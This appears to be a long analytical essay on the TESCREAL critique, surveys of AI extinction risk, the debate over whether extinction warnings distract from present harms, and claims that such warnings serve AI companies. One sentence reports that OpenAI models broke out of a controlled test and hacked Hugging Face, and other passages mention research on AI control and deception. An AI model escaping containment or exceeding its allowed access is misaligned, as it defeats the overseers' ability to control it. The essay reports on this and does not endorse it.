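Torres found the email while searching the archives. Bostrom learned of the search and published the text himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the email disgusting and said that he had apologised within a day of sending it and that it did not represent his views "then or now". He said that he had no expertise on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups and would leave that debate to others.

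EdCentral reported that the University of Oxford condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. Bostrom has since added a passage from the investigation's outcome, dated August 2023, in which the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

Torres found the apology evasive, and this is fair on one point. Bostrom says the email never represented his views, but in 1996 he wrote that he believed its central claim. He has apologised for the whole message without saying whether he now thinks that claim is false.

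The email is good evidence of what a future leader of the field was willing to say on the list, where some subscribers objected. It does not appear to mention eugenics, as the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell noted, so it is weak evidence that these movements descend from eugenics. The published passages on fertility support that claim much better.

### Does the ancestry matter?

Even a complete history of these movements' ideas would not settle whether AI could kill everyone. The argument that machines may surpass people, improve themselves and pursue bad goals does not depend on any assumption about race or about which humans are more intelligent, and it would be just as strong or weak if someone had learned it from a eugenicist.

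These movements' intellectual roots matter more to their hopes for humanity than to their fears. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent failure to reach humanity's potential, so someone has to decide what that potential is. If those deciding have inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence, critics have good reason to distrust their answer.

Whether voluntary enhancement counts as eugenics depends largely on the definition. Bostrom says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favours giving parents wide choice, including over some enhancements. He notes that academics sometimes use the word broadly enough to cover genetic screening during fertility treatment, which is routine in Britain and the United States. Torres did not invent the label, since philosophers already use "liberal eugenics" for the view that such choices should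 be left to parents. But a couple who screen for a fatal disease would also be eugenicists in this sense, and the word still makes most readers think of forced sterilisation.

The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemned the worst of the old eugenics programmes, namely their coercion and their assumptions about race and class. Opponents still object that inequality will grow if only the rich can buy enhancements, and that people with unwanted traits will face more stigma. These objections are serious and do not depend on proving a link to Huxley.

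### One utopia, opposite policies

Torres illustrates the shared utopia with an imaginary Silicon Valley party. One guest wants superintelligence to replace humanity, another wants to upload human minds so that people can join it, and a third wants to halt research until engineers can give it human values. They disagree about how to proceed, but all hope that conscious posthumans will fill the universe. Torres considers this a religion in which AGI replaces God and uploading offers eternal life.

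Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the world will soon become very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

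A single label for these movements doesn't help predict what policies each would support, just as a label covering both Republicans and Democrats wouldn't help a voter choose between them. Torres, who has supported a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research, is closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

Torres would answer that the reasons for a pause matter, because Yudkowsky wants one partly to keep utopia possible. When someone asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, because there would still be a chance of reaching the stars. Torres asks what someone who thinks this way would refuse to do to reach paradise.

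Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that the kind of moratorium Torres wants would also need some threat of force. The actual conduct Torres complains of, such as raising money and advising governments, is what most movements do. The obvious exception is Bankman-Fried's fraud, which Brennan notes effective altruists condemned. Yudkowsky's answer is still alarming, but it concerns what he would tolerate to stop AGI, and Andreessen would reject it completely.

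### Does the vision drive the race?

Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google want profits, but calls the ideologies "no less integral" to the race. The later essay makes the stronger claim that nobody can fully explain the race without all seven, and challenges the philosopher Seth Lazar, who has called the acronym polemical, to try to do so.

Cosmism is the easiest to leave out. Goertzel's manifesto appeared only in the year DeepMind began, and although Legg had worked for Goertzel, nobody at DeepMind needed to be a cosmist. Effective altruism also had little to do with starting the race. Its money came later, so it helps explain how the race continued.

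The astrophysicist Adam Becker makes a similar criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that if engineers align AI and avoid an apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. Becker thinks this is badly wrong because energy, space and human lives are limited, and accepting those limits forces people to face political choices they would rather avoid. His central argument does not depend on tracing these hopes to eugenics, which makes it easier to defend.

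The political scientist Henry Farrell admired the book but was less sure what the ideology had caused. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, recalls Max Weber's theory that Calvinists worked and saved because they feared damnation, and so accumulated the capital that modern industry needed. He suggests that hopes of immortality may likewise have led people to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative, but he allows that they may not have.

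Weber's view that capitalism, once established, no longer needed religious support fits AI funding rather well. Anthropic soon stopped depending on the believers who had backed its first two funding rounds. Commercial motives explain the present scale of the race much better than the TESCREAL ideologies do, but the ideologies help to explain why some companies made AGI their goal so early.

Military motives are harder to separate from the ideas. Farrell reports, from private conversations, that prominent Biden officials expected AI to begin improving itself soon, and says this was the main reason for denying China the most advanced chips. If so, a belief that came partly from Vinge and Yudkowsky made an old rivalry more urgent. But outsiders cannot check those conversations, and Washington had been restricting Chinese access to chips since the first Trump administration. Farrell's account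 is more convincing as an explanation of the attempt in Biden's last days to divide the world into three zones of access to chips.

### Present harm and the 2026 study of anti-Blackness

Gebru and Torres say that the pursuit of AGI causes harm, partly because a system meant to do everything cannot be properly tested, as a spam filter can. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes that AGI has no agreed definition. Gebru and Torres also say that large models use a lot of energy, and that companies can avoid responsibility for what their models do by describing them as if they were people. They argue that talk of safety lets those companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while selling unsafe products.

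Testing is difficult, but not as hopeless as this suggests, since companies and government institutes do test general models for particular dangers. The harms also don't depend on a eugenic motive, since a biased hiring tool does the same damage whatever its designer believes. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, makes the stronger claim that discriminatory attitudes within the movement result in harmful systems. Establishing that would require showing that those attitudes affected the systems' design.

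Silva and Oduro's November 2026 survey of conference papers, which also traced the growth of safety research, comes closest to testing whether such a bias affects research. It draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity as a whole. Silva and Oduro predicted that safety research would therefore leave out harm to Black people, and tested this by using language models to check titles and abstracts.

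| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety papers | 2,182 |
| Safety papers that mention race | 8 |
| Safety papers that name Black communities | 0 |
| Ethics papers that name Black communities | 77 of 4,226 |
| Papers focused on race, in either field | 254 |
| Race-focused papers that describe the harm in safety terms | 3 |

The zero results partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the models to class social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a danger from highly capable systems. They disclose this, and they also looked at where race-focused papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the race-focused ones, a result that does not depend on how safety is distinguished from ethics.

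Some of the omissions have consequences. Several papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers published these findings as ethics research, although a safety measure caused the harm.

Silva and Oduro measured the absence of race from safety papers but cannot explain it. They take the link to eugenics from Gebru and Torres without testing it. They checked only safety and ethics papers for race, so their results cannot show whether safety researchers ignore it more than other computer scientists do. Their figures also fit badly with the idea that visions of apocalypse control the field's daily work. Only 28 safety papers (1.3%) dealt with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although many safety researchers publish such work outside conferences.

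### Without the bundle

The movements share members, and those members are much alike, which anyone who rejects the seven-part bundle still has to explain. Zoe Cremer, a critic of effective altruism whom Torres quotes, describes a community that prizes intelligence and reveres certain people for having it. Torres's examples are Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Alexander, Ord and William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, all of them white men. Seven famous people may not be representative, but Ahmed's team also found a narrow range of degrees and reading lists, and Farrell calls the community "monocultural". He adds that its members are far from stupid and mostly no more hypocritical than other people.

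Agreement among people in these movements is weaker evidence because the people are similar. Ten forecasters who have read the same books and argued on the same websites do not provide ten independent estimates of the risk from AI. Their shared picture of a good future has the same weakness, because people from other backgrounds had little part in forming it. Many people might not want to live for a thousand years or become software. If a definition of catastrophe includes never getting the chance to do so, their consent to it matters more than another philosopher's.

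## How experts and the public received the warnings, and whether they distract from present harms

Most published AI researchers work outside the existential-risk networks, so their views are a useful check on the warnings. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those contacted. Grace's organization, AI Impacts, is close to the networks, but the respondents were a much broader group.

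### What AI researchers think

Of these researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

Other respondents estimated the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, with the same result, and their median was 10%. But extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% when Grace's team asked about only the next hundred years. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction (*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025)).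 The survey is good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but it does little to support any particular percentage.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Before a Harvard event on existential risk, the audience answered nearly the same question, and the median reply fell between 40% and 60%. People who attend a discussion of extinction are not typical. Grace's survey may have had a milder form of this problem, since 85% of the researchers she contacted did not reply.

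*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This suggests that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners. But the result concerns policy, and researchers could want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, so it does not change the 5% figure.

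Individual researchers have given much higher figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. A colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Paul Christiano then warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collected other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave an estimate of about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave one of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make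 mathematicians obsolete?*).

One cannot average an estimate that has no date with one that assumes no regulation. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects more generally that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that nobody can calculate the figure from past cases. Readers can still learn from the numbers how worried a well-informed person is, which they can't learn from "AI could be dangerous". But the numbers are a poor guide to what the profession thinks, because journalists quote the most alarmed researchers.

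### What the public thinks

In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

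Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't tell us how big they think the risk is. In the forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, one participant complained that a similar question was ambiguous because it could mean either "how worried are you, given how likely you think this is?" or "how bad would this be?" Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could honestly answer "very concerned" to the second.

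The question also leaves open who or what would pose the threat. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. So many of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments.

Polls that ask how likely extinction is produce much lower numbers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% did both, so most of the voters who named AI as a top issue must have had other reasons.

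Answers also depend on whether the question mentions AI. In March 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*).

| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
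| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | The two most important issues | 6% named AI |

Offering a middle answer also changes the result. When the Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, with no middle option, and 34% chose good. Wording affects the size of the gap, but Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys he compared.

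Headlines have overstated the poll results. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents in one September poll saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll that month. But people can see a risk without being terrified, and most seem to want caution more than a ban. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

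Americans are increasingly divided along political lines over the risks of AI. The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Later that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The warnings that September did not clearly change people's general view of AI. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

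### Two warnings from 2025

Two publications from 2025 brought the argument to many new readers. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In one ending AI kills almost everyone, and in the other a slowdown lets people stay in control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would wipe out humanity.

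Vice President JD Vance told columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, though he doubted the United States could pause if China did not. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which became a bestseller. Adam Becker attacked the book in *The Atlantic*, much as he had attacked the movement's hopes in his own.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, answered both works in detail. He argued that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. Human researchers had produced every major design advance since 2023, and attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two. Research spending had risen nearly fivefold, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

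The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as models approach that limit. The claim that people control every stage of AI research has also become harder to defend, now that AI does a growing share of that work. El Louadi was right that a runaway explosion had not happened, but the two works predicted a future one, so its absence in 2025 did not refute them. He also wrote that both works treat disaster as almost certain. That is true of the book, but *AI 2027* has an ending in which people survive.

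He also complained that these stories divert attention and money from the problems of surveillance, job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

### The distraction argument

Critics had been making this complaint since 2023. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who study the harms of AI, argued in Scientific American for a focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype", and the journal *Nature* published an editorial along the same lines. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

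1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both of its premises. They point out that executives had power over policy long before anyone discussed extinction, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down their risks. They also see little evidence that AI companies talk mainly about the future, since companies have reason to respond to present failures that damage their brands. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images in February 2024, Google's chief executive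 called them "unacceptable" and the company switched the feature off.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is limited evidence that the warnings did not distract from present harms, because legislators had already spent months on the vetoed bill that they could have spent on something else.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because worrying about one danger of a technology can make people notice others. But they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing prejudice from training data helps people who face discrimination but may do nothing about a system that pursues its own goals.

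*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Calling extinction a distraction therefore assumes that its probability is very low. Someone who agrees with Hubinger could equally call biased hiring software the distraction. Much of this dispute is about how likely catastrophe is, which evidence about attention cannot settle.

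### The experiment by Hoes and Gilardi

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

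The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

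| Effect of reading extinction headlines | Experiment | Change | Scale | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | +0.28 | 1–5 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | +0.25 | 1–5 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | +0.18 | 1–5 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | +0.12 | 1–5 | No |
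| Impact of immediate harm | May | −0.42 | 1–10 | Just short (p = 0.051) |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | +0.11 | 1–10 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | +0.36 | 1–10 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | +0.07 | 1–10 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their worry about present harms. In every group, participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

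The exception is the May experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. The drop was about 5% of the scale's range, which is not trivial given that the main effect in February was about 7%. It disappeared in June, in a larger sample. That is reassuring, although each participant rated one statement of each kind in May and all of them in June.

Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms as about equal, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. This suggests that such ratings are a poor measure of what people would give up to prevent either kind of harm.

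The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants could rate each harm without trading it off against others, and the questionnaire reminded all of them that present harms exist. Editors choosing a front page, legislators deciding which bill to take up and foundations dividing their budgets do have to make trade-offs and get no such reminder, so the experiment cannot show what they do.

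### Money and attention for present harms

Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search trends showing that interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while warnings of extinction were in the news. But interest in almost everything about AI rose after ChatGPT's release, so nobody knows whether interest in these topics would have risen more without the warnings.

Funders also continued to support the critics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the foundation added $1.33 million over three years. The earlier grant was still running, so Ford's yearly support for the group rose from about $114,000 to about $557,000. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present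 harms and public benefits, without saying over how many years.

Existential-risk donors still spend far more than most groups working on present harms could hope to. Coefficient Giving put $157 million into technical AI safety in 2025 alone. Moskovitz and Tuna choose causes by the methods of effective altruism, so without the fear of AI they would more likely have paid for malaria nets or pandemic preparedness than for research on discrimination. If extinction warnings diverted their money, they probably diverted it from aid to poor people in other countries.

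### Where the critics still have a case

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between distraction in individuals and distraction in institutions. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the first, but says the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliamentary committee, for example, has a fixed number of hearings to divide between bias and extinction, even if its members worry about both. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

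Congress is one example of limited capacity. Hardly any members employ someone who works only on AI, so an adviser who spends a month on catastrophic risk has a month less for surveillance or software used in hiring. Britain is another example. Sunak's fear of catastrophe helped create its AI institute, and when Labour ministers narrowed the institute's work in 2025, they kept security and excluded bias. Politics drove that decision, not the networks, but ministers would have found it harder to exclude bias from an institute founded to study discrimination.

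The House of Lords shared the critics' concern, calling fears for human existence exaggerated and saying that they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. It did not rule out catastrophe, however. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports this, adds that even a debate between future and present harms tends to overlook poorer countries, and mentions the disinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before chatbots existed. American or British opinion polls cannot measure this neglect.

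Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that existential-risk advocates, accelerationists and critics of present harms all describe the future as largely fixed, and so narrow the choices that governments consider. They compared one text from each camp, which can show how the camps argue but not how governments respond. They also describe the European AI Act as informed mainly by critics of present harms, which suggests that those critics have sometimes won the competition for attention. Biden's executive order likewise covered discrimination and privacy as well as dangerous models.

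The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is strongest where time or staff are scarce, and weakest for large laws that can cover many subjects. To prove it, researchers would have to find harms that a particular committee, newspaper or funder dropped because it took up extinction risk.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that presenting all AI safety work as protection against extinction could turn people who reject predictions of extinction against safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, problems that engineers face in ordinary systems.

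*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Yet respondents supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners for those policies may therefore not need the extinction argument, and using it could reduce their support among conservatives.

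## Whether extinction warnings serve the interests of AI companies

AI companies could benefit from warnings about extinction in several ways. The warnings might advertise the companies' products by implying that AI is powerful enough to end the world. They might lead to rules that rich companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. They might also justify building AI fast, so that a careful developer builds it first. Critics often make these charges together, but each rests on different premises and needs its own evidence.

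### Warnings as advertising

The claim that extinction warnings work as marketing depends on three assumptions: the warnings make people think AI is more capable than they otherwise would, people who think so invest or buy more, and the company gains more from this than it loses by alarming everyone else. Calling the warnings a marketing strategy also requires showing that companies issue them for this reason.

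Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* argues that people who fear AI add to the hype by exaggerating the sector's importance and value, according to Eye magazine's summary. KQED, which interviewed them, described AI's boosters and doomers as "flip sides of the same coin". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, mocked the 2023 extinction statement as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction, experts warn*. "Ghost stories are contagious," she said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop.

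A law professor who knew many of the signatories wrote in Flux in 2023 that "Doomsaying is great marketing". A business that hears that AI could end humanity may fear falling behind competitors who use it, and a government may fear falling behind China. The professor still thought most of the signatories were sincerely afraid.

Marc Andreessen, who disagrees with these critics about almost everything else, suspects that the warnings are motivated by vanity. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

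*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes the most elaborate case that extinction warnings serve AI companies. It argues that ordinary hype ends when a product disappoints, while "deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check the promise and funding continues. Threats of extinction help by holding people's attention and making technology leaders look like guardians of the future. The paper supports this with public statements by AI leaders but does not measure how investors responded to them. The theory also treats both Altman's call for regulation and Andreessen's opposition to it as ways for the technology elite to keep power, so it is hard to say what conduct would count against it. The paper also wrongly places the Future of Life Institute's pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony of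 May 2023, when the letter came nearly eight weeks before.

The warnings did not originate as marketing. Vinge raised the possibility of extinction in 1993, and Yudkowsky was writing about unsafe AI by 2001, years before companies were selling chatbots. Marketing could still explain why companies repeat the warnings.

There seems to be no direct test of whether extinction warnings move investors or customers. The nearest evidence is about share prices. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the type of AI risk they covered, and checked whether shares that moved with each type of news earned different returns. Only the category labelled misinformation showed a reliable difference. The shares that responded most positively to news in that category earned about half a percentage point a month more than those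 that responded least. But the peaks in that news came mainly from stories about laws, executive orders and voluntary commitments, so Shen thinks investors were reacting to policy. The category closest to extinction, the safety and failure of AI systems, did not yield a usable measure.

Investors seem to respond to new products. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 model releases by leading developers and 36 by other developers. In the three trading days around a release, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by an average of about 1.1 percentage points for the leading developers and 0.3 points for the others. If a company can raise interest in AI by releasing a better model, it has less need to do so with extinction warnings.

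A similar study of warnings would be difficult because other news can affect share prices at the same time. Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out, but the company had forecast a huge rise in sales six days earlier.

There is even less evidence about customers. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons, came up at only 4% of the top 100 and an estimated 0.4% of the top 1,000, which implies that they came up at none of the 100 lower-ranked companies in the sample. Customers could be impressed by a warning without listing the danger among their own risks, but there is little sign that they are thinking about it.

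### The Mythos episode

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release. About two months later the company added safeguards and put the model on sale. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a routine: "Scare, hype, release." In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he traces it to 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous and later released it. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark worked on that announcement before they helped found Anthropic. Marcus also points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos warnings.

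Sales are a simpler explanation for Anthropic's valuation than extinction warnings, although the timing of the warnings fits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Anthropic's annual revenue pace was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in August, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. It had therefore grown more than fivefold by May, partly because programmers wanted its coding tools. That growth gave investors who saw the figures a reason to invest regardless of the warnings.

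The same delay can count as evidence of sincerity. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, called the decision to withhold Mythos "quite a costly one" and thought the model could have pushed Anthropic's revenue pace into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on an effective altruism forum, replies that he gives no source for that figure, and that Anthropic may have been building excitement for a model that was not ready before its flotation. Outsiders would need to know whether Anthropic could have sold Mythos in the spring to tell whether it gave up revenue or gained publicity by announcing an unfinished product.

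GPT-2 and Mythos are also poor examples of extinction warnings. With GPT-2, OpenAI worried mainly about fake news, and the main concern with Mythos was hacking. The hacking concern has looked better founded since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Warnings can do a company considerable harm. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and so encouraging opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that people distrusted the industry because it had not yet delivered on its promises. In June 2026 the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings prompted the restriction, but a company that tells officials its technology is dangerous has to expect some of them to act on the warning.

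The warnings have clearly raised money from people who believed them, though critics seldom have this in mind. Early backers such as Musk at OpenAI and Tallinn at Anthropic wanted a safer company. But their money mattered mainly at the start, and investors with ordinary commercial reasons later supplied nearly all the rest.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers because they wanted a day without legal competition. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI forty years later. His "Baptists" sincerely fear AI, and his "bootleggers" are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win.

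The argument that extinction warnings serve large AI companies is a theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes rules to its own advantage. It assumes that the warnings make strict rules more likely, that those rules burden small companies more than large ones, and that large companies gain more from weaker competition than they pay to comply. To prove that this is a deliberate strategy, critics must also show that companies support the rules in order to weaken competition.

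Andreessen counts paid safety researchers among the bootleggers because their salaries depend on fear. By that standard he is an interested party too, since his firm invests in AI start-ups that would have to obey the rules. Andreessen, who was on the board of Meta, said in 2023 that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel". Confino (2023) asked Andreessen's firm which companies he meant for *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, but it declined to give examples.

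In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. The same month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. Meta was giving away its models, and strict rules could have made that harder, so LeCun too had an interest in the outcome. Whittaker, who wants more regulation, told Context that she also feared the industry would have too much influence over it.

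The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Gizmodo's *Trump AI czar is trying to take down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies.

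Nearly everyone in the quarrel had money or political influence at stake. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm had invested in it. Musk, who ran the rival company xAI, sided with Sacks. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" for trying to regulate the whole country through California.

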